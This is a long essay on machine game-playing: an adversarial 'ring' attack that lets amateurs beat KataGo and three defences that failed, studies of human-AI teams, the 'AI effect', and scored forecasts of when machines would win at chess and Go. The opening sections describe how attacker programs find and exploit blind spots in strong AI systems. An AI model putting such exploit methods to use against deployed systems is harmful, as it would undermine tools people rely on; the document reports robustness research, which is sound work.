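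Pelrine's success against KataGo is the best modern evidence that humans can exploit a flaw in a much stronger machine, though a machine found the flaw. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals trained with it, but as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited the weakness before. The search took the equivalent of one graphics processor running for six years. Pelrine could understand the attack and carry it out himself because it is a plan, not a memorised sequence of moves.

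### Superhuman on average, beatable in a corner

The attacker plays Go badly. A novice on the team beat it, and it ranked as a novice over more than 2,300 games during a month on KGS. Yet it beats KataGo, which beats the world's best professionals.

Self-play explains how this can happen. The program learns to handle the positions that arise in games against its own copies, and large rings rarely arise in those games. If a ring decides one game in 10,000, a program that misjudges every ring loses at most one extra game in 10,000, so training does little to correct the mistake. An opponent who can steer the game towards a ring can exploit the mistake every time.

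An equilibrium strategy has no weakness of this kind, and in theory idealised forms of self-play reach such a strategy. The ring attack shows how far from equilibrium a very strong Go program can be. Michael Bowling's group calculated how much a perfect opponent could win against the poker program Cepheus, but Go is far too large for anyone to do the same.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the ring itself was the problem. They took a position from a real game and changed the colour of one stone, which broke the ring but left the score, the best moves and the safety of every group almost unchanged. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. David Wu, who created KataGo, has suggested that networks like his cannot judge groups that form a closed loop.

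The forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* has a point on a strict reading of "superhuman", since a prepared amateur now beats KataGo more often than not. But KataGo still beats anyone who plays ordinary good Go, including the world champion, so it is superhuman only against opponents who do not know the trick.

A commenter on the post wrote that KataGo might have one or two bugs that extra training would remove, or it might have so many misjudgements that people would always find a new attack.

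### Three defences that failed

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried to fix the weakness in three ways. Wu had been using the simplest since December 2022, starting a small share of KataGo's self-play games, at first 0.08 per cent, from positions with rings in them. This stopped the original attacker, but not new attackers trained against the improved networks.

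For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained a new attacker against the result, and did this nine times. The final version handled every attacker it had trained against but lost to new ones. One of these won 81 per cent of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move. Training that attacker took less than 5 per cent of the computing used to train the defender.

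Third, they tested whether the weakness came from the type of network, which builds up its view of the board from small patches. They built a professional-level Go program on a transformer, the kind of network behind chatbots, and the ring beat that too. They suspect the cause is self-play, because training a program against an opponent that plays the same way does little to push it to explore.

For the results in the table, the researchers trained the attacker further against later versions of KataGo. The 27 per cent figure comes from their summary, *Beyond the Board*.

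| KataGo version | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023, trained on rings | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, trained on rings | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, trained on rings | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024, trained on rings | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of the arms race | 65,536 | 42% |

The defences made attackers work harder and win less often. But most of the new attacks were variations on the ring, so the weakness looks more like one deep misunderstanding than a few bugs. People see hardly any difference between the variations, and a novice can learn to defend against all of them from a short explanation, but KataGo did not transfer what it learned from one to the next.

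The team also found an unrelated exploit, which it called the gift attack. KataGo gives away two stones, and then the rule against repeating an earlier position stops it from recapturing. The attack won 91 per cent of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but far fewer when it searched more. Some evidence therefore suggests that new flaws will keep appearing.

*A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still lists attacks on KataGo among the known imperfections of such programs. KataGo moved to transformer networks in 2026, and AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* reports much stronger analysis with fewer misreadings of complicated fights. The extra strength does not guarantee protection against the ring attack, since the transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained was also vulnerable.

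### A two-stone start

A match in Seoul in July 2026 showed how large the gap is in ordinary play. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo. According to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), humans can no longer compete with the top programs on even terms, so he received two free stones and a time advantage intended to make the sides roughly equal. He had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and, according to Yangcheng Evening News's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), was not allowed to compute while he was thinking.

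Shin lost the first game heavily and won the other two by 4.5 and 11.5 points. His two-stone handicap was worth a lead of about 18 points, so he needed only to keep some of it. Before the deciding game he said he would avoid fights and hold on to secure territory, and Guancha's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) describes a game without a fierce struggle in the middle. Levy had a similar plan, but he played without a handicap.

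Many people in the Go world had thought even one win would be a success for Shin. The best human seems to be about two stones weaker than KataGo under those time limits. Pelrine, a much weaker player than Shin, had beaten a version of KataGo while giving it a nine-stone handicap.

### Playing with the computer

In 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov tried playing with a computer instead of against one. He met Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a format he called Advanced Chess, in which each player had a PC running a chess program during the game. A month earlier he had beaten Topalov 4–0 in rapid games without computers, but in León they drew 3–3. Kasparov (2010), in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, explains that the programs caught both players' tactical errors, so his superior calculation no longer gave him an advantage.

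That match compared two teams, so it could not show whether a team beats a program alone. In the late 1970s, Levy had quite easily beaten David Slate, one of the programmers of CHESS 4.7, who was using the program as a partner.

A better test came in 2005, when the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament open to any combination of people and computers. Kasparov reports that teams of humans and machines dominated even the strongest computers, and that Hydra, which crushed Adams that year, was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. Two American amateurs using three computers won the tournament, beating grandmasters who had better equipment.

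Kasparov concluded that a good process matters more than strong players or strong machines. The amateurs were skilled at directing their programs to look very deeply into particular positions. But they also had three programs to compare, and this was only one tournament, so the evidence for his formula is weak. The evidence that people added something to programs in 2005 is stronger. The German correspondence player Arno Nickel, who had days for each move and could consult other programs, also beat Hydra in both games of a match around that time. Levy told his interviewer that September that a top grandmaster with a program was much stronger than either alone. He guessed that two players of equal strength might gain 100 rating points by working together, which would mean scoring 64 per cent against one of them alone.

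### When the human stopped helping

Levy's guess depends on the partners being about equal. A human partner can help only by changing the program's choice, and a change can repair a mistake or spoil a good move. Suppose a player repairs half of the program's mistakes but also wrongly overrules one good move in 50. If the program makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 moves, the player repairs 50 and spoils 18 good moves. If the program makes only one mistake in 1,000 moves, the same player spoils about 20 good moves and has an even chance of repairing the one mistake, so the program would do better alone.

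Programs improved in this way. Rating lists for chess programs now put the strongest above 3600, while the highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. The scales are not quite comparable, but with a 700-point gap the weaker side scores fewer than two points in 100 games. Programmers also automated the amateurs' special skill, so modern programs choose for themselves which lines to search more deeply.

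Correspondence chess provides the longest record of people working with machines, because its international federation allows players to use programs. In 2003 Harding was sure that a skilful human could still play better than a computer at correspondence pace. In recent world championship finals, though, the great majority of games have been draws, so whatever the players add rarely wins a game. They may still contribute something, since chess is probably a draw with good play and a small improvement may not change the result. Nobody ran a controlled match between the best program and the best human-machine team, so the date is uncertain, but people probably stopped making a useful difference at normal speeds within about ten years of the Playchess tournament.

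A person who knows about a specific blind spot can still help a much stronger program. Someone who had played Go for a few months and had heard about the ring from a friend could sit beside KataGo and keep it from losing to Pelrine.

### Teams in other work

Experiments outside games show a similar pattern. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to help where the people were better than the AI and to hurt where the AI was better. Teams also did better at creating content than at making decisions.

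*From Tool to Teammate* (2025) reports a trial in which 70 clinicians worked through diagnostic cases. Those with conventional resources scored 75 per cent. Those who combined their own assessment with an AI system's scored 82 per cent when they went first and 85 per cent when the AI did. The AI alone scored 90 per cent. The trial shows that the AI helped the clinicians but gives no sign that they improved on its results. The difference between the AI and the teams could have been chance, so the trial does not show that the clinicians made those results worse.

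Many studies never test the AI alone, so they cannot show whether the person using it still contributes. In a 2025 experiment with 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble, individuals with AI did about as well as two-person teams without it. That is good evidence for giving people AI, but it does not show whether the AI would have done as well alone.

The most discouraging result comes from Andrew Bean and colleagues (2026), who gave about 1,300 members of the public in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. The language models, working alone, named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5 per cent, no better than a comparison group who used whatever sources they would normally use. Users often left out important details, and some did not take up the model's correct suggestions.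 The models were from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions.

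## What winning was said to prove, before and after

Before machines won at chess and Go, some well-known people thought that only a generally intelligent machine could do it. Afterward, many commentators said the victories had little to do with intelligence. The early claim was false, and the later one was partly right, depending on what the commentator meant by intelligence.

### A machine that could also write plays

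In 1989 Garry Kasparov beat a forerunner of Deep Blue in a two-game match. According to Hoekenga, he then said that a computer able to beat the world champion would also be able to read the best books, write the best plays and know everything about history, literature and people. "That's impossible," he added. He was arguing that a computer could not master chess without also having many other abilities. In a separate interview that year, he relied instead on machines' lack of intuition.

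The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had made a similar guess ten years earlier in his book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He thought that a program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence and moods like a person's, and that it might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

After Deep Blue won, people said the same about Go. The New York Times wrote in July 1997 that a program beating a human Go champion would be a sign that artificial intelligence was becoming "as good as the real thing".

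These claims were empirical because they implied that the winning program would be able to do other things. Deep Blue could do nothing on Kasparov's list and could not play checkers. Chinook played only checkers, Logistello only Othello and AlphaGo only Go. Watson answered quiz questions about history and literature but could not play chess. Programs that can discuss books and write plays arrived about 25 years after Deep Blue, but they learned from huge amounts of text and owed little to chess programs.

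The newspaper's claim is the easiest to defend because it called a Go victory only a sign. AlphaGo won by learning from examples, and the much more general systems that appeared within about seven years also learned that way. But AlphaGo could only play Go.

### The optimists' version

Many AI researchers shared Kasparov's assumption that good chess requires general intelligence, and concluded that whoever built a good chess program would learn how general intelligence works. In 1949 Claude Shannon hoped that chess would "act as a wedge" in attacking more important problems. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote in 1958 that the builder of a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. According to Hoekenga, early researchers hoped that work on such intellectual tasks would eventually help explain vision and language.

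By 1991 some leading chess programmers were disappointed with research on computer chess. *The Current and Future Role of Chess in Artificial Intelligence* (Levinson, Hsu and colleagues, 1991) presents their views for a conference panel. Jonathan Schaeffer, one of the panellists, thought most of the work was "engineering, not science". A faster program was usually a stronger one, so programmers spent their time making a routine 10 per cent faster instead of working on longer-term problems such as learning. No competitive chess program used AI researchers' methods for representing knowledge, because those methods were too slow.

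Another panellist, David Wilkins, listed techniques that had spread from chess to other parts of AI, mostly search methods. Tony Marsland thought the rest of the field should copy the regular tournaments, which showed clearly which methods worked. These benefits are real but much smaller than the ones Newell, Shaw and Simon had in mind.

### After the wins

Hofstadter changed his mind in February 1996, when Deep Blue won a game in its first match against Kasparov. He told a reporter that he used to think chess required thought, and now realised that it did not. Kasparov also changed his mind, and later wrote that Deep Blue was intelligent only in the way a programmable alarm clock is (Kasparov, 2010). He quoted the British neural-network researcher Igor Aleksander, who in 2000 had called the match a great triumph for programmers, but no rival to the intelligence that helps people lead their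 lives.

Researchers call this pattern the *AI effect*. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) defines it as the tendency to assume that a task requires intelligence while machines fail at it, and to decide that it does not once they succeed. Kasparov and Hofstadter had predicted that no machine could master chess without general intelligence, and they were right to give up that prediction when one did, though people often treat such a change as a kind of cheating. They would have been unreasonable only if they had then made the same prediction about the next game with the same confidence.

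Others had never been impressed by chess. Gonçalves writes that Alan Turing was happy with chess as a first test of machine intelligence until 1949, when his critics Geoffrey Jefferson and Michael Polanyi dismissed it as bound by rules and demanded mastery of language. Turing's 1950 test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, was partly a concession to them. Robert Levinson, who chaired the 1991 panel, wrote six years before Kasparov's defeat that chess programs resembled human masters only in playing strength. Jefferson, Polanyi and Levinson did not move the goalposts. Comparing one person's prediction with another person's verdict can easily give the impression that sceptics in general did.

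A few commentators took the opposite view. The columnist Charles Krauthammer titled his article on the match "Be Afraid" and compared Deep Blue to an ape that had just straightened its back and made its first arrow. He also suggested that it had passed a version of Turing's test, because Kasparov suspected that a human was choosing its moves. Krauthammer was still treating chess as evidence of much wider ability, as Kasparov had in 1989. Drew McDermott's judgement that Deep Blue was "a little bit intelligent" has held up better, because it allows a machine to be good at one thing without being good at everything.

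### What carried over

Critics who called Deep Blue narrow were right. Its chips could only generate and score chess moves, and programmers had set most of its scoring features by hand with the help of grandmasters. Almost nothing in the chips or the scoring features was useful for other tasks.

AlphaZero was narrow in a different way. DeepMind used one fairly general learning method for chess, shogi and Go but trained a separate network for each game, so the network that played chess could not play Go.

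DeepMind also took the method beyond board games. In 2022 its program AlphaTensor treated the search for faster ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers) as a single-player game in which each move is a step in the calculation. In arithmetic that uses only 0 and 1, it found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications, down from 49 in the best known method, which dated from 1969. In 2024 AlphaProof, which combined AlphaZero's approach with a language model, solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. There was a good case after 1997 for dismissing game-playing research as a dead end, but doing so after AlphaZero would have been a mistake.

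### Winning and understanding

Many people discounted Deep Blue because they thought it lacked an inner life. Hoekenga writes that their reasons included that it felt no emotions, was not conscious and missed the psychological side of the game. The Yale computer scientist David Gelernter argued that consciousness may depend on brain chemistry that silicon might never reproduce, and he called the gap between human and machine permanent.

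These objections may be correct, and no chess result is evidence for or against them. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites the philosopher Ned Block, who argued that a system could produce humanlike outputs without any genuine cognitive processing. His example was a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation and looks up the right one.

Deep Blue had a table covering all positions with five or fewer pieces on the board, from which it could read off the best move. The match never reached such a position. If it had, Deep Blue would have played perfectly, though looking up an answer hardly counts as understanding an endgame.

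Whether a program understands a game is therefore a separate question from whether it can win, and people go wrong when they treat an answer to one as an answer to the other. For example, a program's lack of understanding is not by itself a reason to expect it to lose.

Two years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, Alan Levinovitz reported in WIRED's *The Mystery of Go* (2014) that programmers were virtually unanimous that computers would eventually beat the best Go players, though many Go players doubted it. He argued, however, that computers cannot "win" at anything until they can feel joy in victory and sadness in defeat. That is a reasonable point about what winning means to people, but no game result could refute it, and it does not help predict who will finish a game with more territory.

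### Experiments on why the standard moves

Turing offered one explanation in 1948. He wrote that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind as on the thing, and that we have little temptation to see intelligence in behaviour we can explain and predict. Two people could therefore disagree about whether the same machine was intelligent because only one had worked out its rules. Most people could grasp in outline how Deep Blue searched, but nobody could say exactly how Kasparov found his moves.

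Psychologists have tested another explanation, that people change their standards because capable machines threaten their sense of being special. Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin began their research at Stanford after AlphaGo's victories, when they noticed that people discussing the news sounded defensive and kept turning to what AI could not yet do. Simmons (2023), in *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*, describes the main experiment:

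1. The researchers listed ten attributes that people share with AI, such as using logic and remembering things, and ten that seem distinctively human, such as having a sense of humour and being moral.
2. They asked 200 people how capable humans and AI were of each. The respondents rated humans higher on all 20, by a little on the shared attributes and by a lot on the others.
3. About 800 other people read an article about either advances in AI or the remarkable attributes of trees.
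4. These readers then rated how essential each attribute was to being human.

People who had read about AI rated the distinctively human attributes as more essential to being human than people who had read about trees did. In a later experiment, merely mentioning that AI was improving had the same effect. The five studies involved 5,111 people in all. Santoro and Monin had also expected people to rate the shared attributes as less essential, but this did not happen. Logic, for example, seemed no less essential to people who had read about machines that are good at it.

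These studies found something slightly different from the AI effect, in which people lower their opinion of a skill once a machine has acquired it. In their summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, the researchers write that they ran the experiments before ChatGPT became widely known, and they ask whether people who now use such tools every day still feel threatened.

In *Compensating for the loss of human distinctiveness*, Cha, Baek and colleagues (2020) had already found a similar pattern in research that started from AlphaGo's defeat of a human champion. People they prompted to compare humans with machines put more weight on attributes such as emotional responsiveness.

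*Our tools redefine what it means to be us* (2025), a set of three experiments on 920 people in China, found that people downgraded abilities they shared with robots. In the first experiment, 240 people either read that robots such as ChatGPT had reached a remarkable capacity for thinking and acting, read that robots were still primitive, or read nothing. They then rated seven abilities, including planning and communication, from 1 (more essential for robots) to 7 (more essential for humans). The average rating was 4.65 among those who read about capable robots, 5.01 among those who read nothing and 5.20 among those who read about primitive robots. The gap between the first two averages is a little under half a standard deviation, a moderate effect.

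The second experiment, with 350 people, had a similar result. Those who had read about capable robots also felt more strongly that the line between humans and machines was blurring. In the third, with 330 people, the researchers changed that feeling directly, and the effect on the ratings was about half as large.

The wording of the question weakens this evidence. Participants had to say whether each ability was more essential for humans or for robots. Someone who had just read that robots plan extremely well might move their answer towards robots without thinking planning any less essential for humans. Santoro and Monin asked only about being human, and found no such drop. The researchers in China offer another explanation for the difference. They asked about abilities like thought, while the earlier lists included things people have long expected of machines, such as doing computations.

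Here is how people's ratings changed after they read about or considered capable machines:

| Research | Abilities that machines show | Traits that machines seem to lack |
|---|---|---|
| Cha and colleagues | No change | More important to being human |
| Santoro and Monin | No change | More important to being human |
| *Our tools redefine what it means to be us* | Less essential for humans, compared with robots | No change |
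| Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2024), in *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind* | Less uniquely human | Less uniquely human |

The last of these fits the theory worst. Jacobs and colleagues questioned 133 people before and after they saw a language model's answers. Afterwards, people gave higher ratings to their own capacities to act and to feel, but thought both were less unique to humans. If they had been defending human distinctiveness, we would expect them to have said that feelings were especially human.

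The closest match to the reactions to Deep Blue may be what Wang (2026), in *Defending Human Identity*, calls competence denial. In a summary of ten studies, she reports that people who think AI can gain only at humans' expense feel that it threatens human identity and respond partly by denying its competence. The reaction was stronger when the AI was better than people at the task.

The experiments make it plausible that discomfort plays some part, but they do not show how much. A more direct test would ask the same people whether a game requires intelligence before a machine wins at it and again afterwards. A statement can also be true even if the motive for making it is defensive. Deep Blue was narrow, even though some people may have called it that because its victory upset them.

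### Naming the result in advance

Anyone who says that machines lack an ability should name in advance the result that would prove them wrong. Kasparov's 1989 statement passes this test, because a champion program that could not write a play would refute it, and such a program later did. Most of the reasons people gave for discounting Deep Blue came without such a result, but one is easy to supply for several of them.

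| Reason for discounting Deep Blue | Result that would answer it |
|---|---|
| It won by brute force | A program that wins while examining far fewer positions, as AlphaGo did |
| It could do only one task | One program that does many tasks well, including some its builders did not prepare it for |
| It could not move its own pieces | A robot arm that plays chess |
| It was not conscious and felt nothing | No result in any game |

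The last reason is not a claim about ability, so it gives no grounds for predicting what machines will fail to do.

Vague words cause the same trouble. *Challenges for an Ontology of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that a person who says "That's not really AI, that's just..." may be reserving the term for machines with general intelligence, or may have changed their mind about whether doing the task counts as AI. A listener can't tell which unless the speaker said beforehand what would count as AI.

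Specialists also find it difficult to say what they mean by intelligence. Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, surveyed researchers in fields from language technology to neuroscience. Of the 303 who completed the survey, only 29 per cent agreed that current systems based on language models were intelligent. Many others gave up after the opening questions about their background. Højer and colleagues take this as a sign that even interested researchers struggle to define the word, though people abandon online surveys for many reasons.

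Those who finished the survey largely agreed on the criteria. About 86 per cent chose generalisation, which the survey defined as successfully handling new types of data and situations. But this definition sets no pass mark, so researchers who accept it can still disagree about whether any system meets it. A usable version might be a prediction that no program will reach a strong amateur's level at ten unfamiliar games after only as much practice as the amateur had. In 1991 Wilkins proposed a games tournament along these lines, with rules that would stop programmers from hand-tailoring an evaluation function to each game.

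## Dated forecasts for chess and Go, scored

Dated forecasts are scored here against the years when Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess (1997) and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol at Go (2016). A forecast is early if it named a year before the win, meaning that machines took longer than the forecaster expected, and late if it named a year after it.

### Forty years of chess forecasts

In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell published the best-known forecast, that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions* puts the wait at 39 years. Simon noted that he had been off by a factor of four, according to *A Prediction Ahead of its Time*.

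Many of the later forecasts come from three occasions when a group answered the same question. On the last evening of the 1982 North American Computer Chess Championship, participants discussed when a program might become world champion. Their guesses ran from five years to never, and the most common was 2000 or shortly after. At the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship in Edmonton, 43 computer scientists and strong players answered a survey, which David Levy and Monty Newborn published in a book. *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Whitley, 1993) copied some of the answers into an internet newsgroup and asked its readers for their own.

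Compute! (1990) reported that Jim Adams of the Association for Computing Machinery expected a computer champion within four years. That October, the builders of Deep Thought wrote in *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990) that their next machine might prevail "perhaps as soon as 1992". The inventor Ray Kurzweil said the same year that a computer would be champion by 2000.

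| Forecaster | Made | Year predicted | Stated reason | Error in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell | 1958 | 1968 | Programs would use a player's rules of thumb | 29 early |
| I.A. Horowitz and P.L. Rothenberg, chess writers | 1963 | Centuries later | Computers were too slow | More than 100 late |
| David Levy, chess master | 1973 | Never | None recorded | – |
| Monty Newborn, programmer | 1982 | 1987 | None recorded | 10 early |
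| Michael Valvo, chess master | 1982 | 1992 | None recorded | 5 early |
| Dan and Kathe Spracklen, programmers | 1982 | 1997 | None recorded | 0 |
| Ken Thompson, builder of Belle | 1982 | After 2002 | Faster search seemed to have stopped helping | At least 5 late |
| Levy | 1986 | 1994 | A line through programs' past ratings | 3 early |
| Feng-hsiung Hsu, designer of Deep Thought | 1989 | 1994 | None recorded | 3 early |
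| Larry Kaufman, chess master | 1989 | 1995 | None recorded | 2 early |
| Robert Hyatt, programmer of Cray Blitz | 1989 | 2000 | None recorded | 3 late |
| Levy | 1989 | 2014 | None recorded | 17 late |
| David Cahlander | 1989 | Never | None recorded | – |
| Kasparov | 1989 | Never | Machines lack intuition and imagination | – |
| Adams | 1990 | 1994 | None recorded | 3 early |
| Hsu's team | 1990 | 1992 | A machine 1,000 times faster | 5 early |
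| Kurzweil | 1990 | By 2000 | The trend in programs' ratings | 0 |
| Hyatt | 1993 | 2010–2020 | Programs could not judge certain pawns | 13 to 23 late |
| Six other newsgroup readers | 1993 | 1994, 1995, 1996, 2003, 2008, 2020 | Mostly none | 3 early to 23 late |
| A seventh reader | 1993 | Never | The champion would refuse to play | – |

Thompson's reason appeared a year earlier in *John McCarthy and computer chess* (mclure, 1981), which reported his view that brute force might have hit a "brick wall". By 1990 he thought that beating the champion was in sight.

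The table has 21 dated forecasts. Eleven were early, eight were late and two were right. Ten of the 21 fell within three years of the event. If the four people who said "never" count as late, twelve forecasts were late and eleven were early. As a group, forecasters were neither too hopeful nor too doubtful about chess.

That verdict depends on which event the forecasts are scored against. The 1997 match was close, and programs became reliably better than the best humans only in about 2005. Scored against 2005, fifteen of the 21 forecasts were early, five were late, and Thompson was right. When a reader asked what the survey question meant, Whitley took it to mean the point when a computer was demonstrably superior to the champion. On that reading, 2005 is the fairer date for the survey and the newsgroup.

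Whitley's readers also disagreed about whether they were predicting one game or a whole match. Two of them guessed that a program would first win a game against the champion in 1996, the year Deep Blue did so. One predicted a match win in 2020, and the other thought it would never happen because no champion would risk a match against machines that kept improving. Deep Blue won a match fifteen months after its first game win. Both readers correctly judged how close programs were to the champion but badly overestimated how much stronger a program had to become to win over six games.

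### Smaller steps in chess

Some forecasts concerned players below the champion. Winter records that in the 1963 television discussion in which Vasily Smyslov compared chess to music, another grandmaster, Yuri Averbakh, expected a machine to be able to compete with masters and even grandmasters in about 35 years, or around 1998. Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen in a tournament in 1988, so Averbakh's date was about ten years too late. The third guest, David Bronstein, guessed that people and machines would have separate championships by 2000. He was right, since computers had had their own world championship since 1974.

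In January 1988 a journalist in Paris asked Kasparov whether a computer would defeat a grandmaster before 2000. He answered "No way" and offered to advise any grandmaster who had difficulty with computers. Ten months later, the grandmaster Bent Larsen lost to a computer. By 1990 Kasparov accepted that a machine examining a billion positions a second might beat most grandmasters, but he told Hsu and colleagues that it would not beat "Karpov and me".

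The researchers who bet against Levy made the opposite mistake. Levy did not lose a match to a program until the end of 1989, so John McCarthy's prediction was eleven years too early. Seymour Papert, who had offered to bet that a program would win within five years, was about fifteen years too early.

### The 1989 survey and Robert Hyatt's second thoughts

The Edmonton survey is the best single record of what informed people expected, because it collected many answers before anyone knew the result. The answers that gave a year averaged 2005, and Whitley judged the median to be about 2000. The median is the better summary, because a few very late answers pull up an average, and this one also had to leave out anyone who answered "never". The median was only about three years late.

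The 1982 participants had also favoured a date around 2000, so the most common expectation among specialists hardly changed over seven years of fast progress and several disappointments.

Hyatt, whose program Cray Blitz had won the world computer championship in 1983 and 1986, gave 2000 as his date in the survey. When Whitley asked in 1993 whether he had changed his mind, he moved the date to between 2010 and 2020. He still believed that a computer would win, but he had been puzzling for two years over one problem in evaluating positions.

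The problem was the isolated passed pawn. A pawn is *passed* when no enemy pawn can stop it from becoming a queen, and *isolated* when no pawn of its own side stands on a neighbouring file to defend it. Some of these pawns win the game, while others tie down the pieces defending them and are lost anyway. A strong player can usually tell which kind a pawn is. A program relying on search would have to look far enough ahead to see the pawn created and every piece on both sides moved to the best square for attacking or defending it.

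Two weeks earlier, Hyatt's program had made such a pawn in a tournament game, rated its position highly, and then got so tied up defending the pawn that it was lucky to draw. In his second example, a program with a large bonus for a rook on the seventh rank kept its rook there when that rank had no pawns to attack and the rook was needed elsewhere. Hyatt concluded that such general rules would get programs past masters, but that Kasparov could survive their tactics and punish their misjudgements.

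Four years later Kasparov lost. Hyatt's diagnosis was good, since IBM's engineers also decided that their machine needed more chess knowledge and spent most of a year adding it. But a program could win a match without judging every passed pawn correctly, as long as it made fewer serious mistakes than its opponent. Identifying the problem also didn't show how long it would take to fix. Hyatt had worked on it for two years without success, and seems to have estimated from that how fast others would solve it.

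### David Levy's record

Levy made more forecasts about games than anyone else in this history, and he knew both chess and programming unusually well. In 1973, five years into his bet, he wrote that the idea of an electronic world champion belonged in a science fiction book. Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be* reprints a 1979 interview in which he was "absolutely sure" that there would be one. He explained that computers would be perhaps 100,000 or a million times faster within a decade. Doubling in speed every two years would have made them 32 times faster, so he correctly forecast the champion but based his forecast on a speedup that was far too large.

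Levy also made less well-known forecasts, including four for 1994 in *The intelligent gamer* (Levy, 1984). At about the same time, *Chessboard Champ* reported his estimate that a microcomputer would be able to beat Belle and Cray Blitz within five to eight years.

| Made | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1968 | No program will beat him in a match within ten years | Right: it took 21 |
| 1973 | No program will become an International Master before 2000 | Wrong: Deep Thought was stronger than that by 1990 |
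| 1979 | He is safe for another five years | Right: he beat Cray Blitz in 1984 |
| 1984 | By 1994 a program will beat a grandmaster in a tournament game | Right: 1988 |
| 1984 | By 1994 a program will play bridge like a strong club player | Probably wrong |
| 1984 | In 1994 Go programs will still be beginners | Roughly right |
| 1984 | In 1994 fewer than 1 per cent of home computer owners will beat the best microcomputer programs at their favourite game | Almost certainly right |
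| Mid-1980s | A microcomputer will beat Belle and Cray Blitz in five to eight years | About right: one beat Deep Thought in 1989 |
| 1986 | A program will reach world champion level in 1994 | 3 years early |
| 1989 | He will lose 4–0 to Deep Thought | Right |
| 1989 | A program will beat the world champion in 2014 | 17 years late |
| 1996 | Kasparov could beat Deep Blue 6–0 | Wrong: Kasparov lost the first game and won 4–2 |
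| After 1994 | A program will reach world champion level at Go in about 2035 | 19 years late |

Levy's forecasts were reliable over periods of ten years or less, especially when he was predicting the results of his own games. Several of those successes were forecasts that something would not happen yet. Such a forecast is right every year until the event happens, so a run of successes is weaker evidence of skill than it looks. In all his worst misses except the one about bridge, he underestimated machines.

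Two accounts of the 1986 forecast give different years. In a 2005 interview with the Computer History Museum, Levy said he had plotted programs' performances against humans by year and fitted a straight line, which reached a match win over the world champion in 1997. He repeated that date to HuffPost in 2016 and said he had published it in his 1986 article, *When Will Brute Force Programs Beat Kasparov?* But Whitley, working from Levy and Newborn's 1991 book, gave the projected year as 1994.

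Both dates could be genuine if the article distinguished playing at a champion's level from winning a match against the champion. Otherwise 1994 is better supported, because it was in print several years before Deep Blue's victory, while Levy's recollections came afterwards. Either date was a good forecast, and much better than the 2014 he gave in Edmonton three years later.

Levy evidently did not trust his own line. He told the museum that grandmasters who visited IBM before the 1997 match had told him the machine was gaining a lot of chess knowledge, but he still thought IBM's team could not improve it enough in fifteen months. He said he had been "conditioned" by years of people predicting faster progress than came. In 2016 he described most of his public predictions as "spot on" and admitted his error about Go, but mentioned neither 2014 nor 6–0.

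### Drawing a line through the ratings

Anyone can repeat Levy's kind of calculation, because programs earned ratings in tournaments against people. Hsu and colleagues wrote that in the 1960s Mac Hack became the first program to match an average tournament player, who is rated about 1500. According to Levy, the best programs of 1974 were rated a little above 1600 on the US scale, and Belle reached 2203 in September 1983. Hsu and colleagues put Deep Thought at 2552 in the summer of 1990. In *Cracking Go* (IEEE Spectrum, 2007), Deep Blue's designer put the world champion's level at about 2900 on the same scale.

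Between 1974 and 1983 programs gained about 600 points in nine years, or 67 a year. Belle still needed about 700, which at that rate would take a little over ten years. Here is the result for three pairs of programs:

| Line drawn through | Points gained per year | Year it reaches 2900 |
|---|---|---|
| Mac Hack (1966) and Belle (1983) | 41 | About 2000 |
| The best programs of 1974 and Belle (1983) | 67 | About 1994 |
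| Belle (1983) and Deep Thought (1990) | 51 | 1997 |

The last line is exact partly by luck. Deep Thought performed at over 2600 in its later games, above its rating, and using that figure moves the date to about 1995. A forecaster in 1984 who used Bobby Fischer's old rating of 2780 as the target would have predicted about 1992. All these dates are still within five years of the match, and finding them took only two ratings and a straight line.

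Hsu's team extrapolated from speed instead of time, and their forecast was a little less accurate. They planned a machine that would examine a billion positions a second, over 1,000 times as many as Deep Thought. Looking one ply further ahead takes about six times as many positions, so a thousandfold increase allows almost four more plies. Each extra ply had added about 200 rating points in the past, so the increase would add about 800. Starting from 2600, that gives 3400, which is 500 above Kasparov's record.

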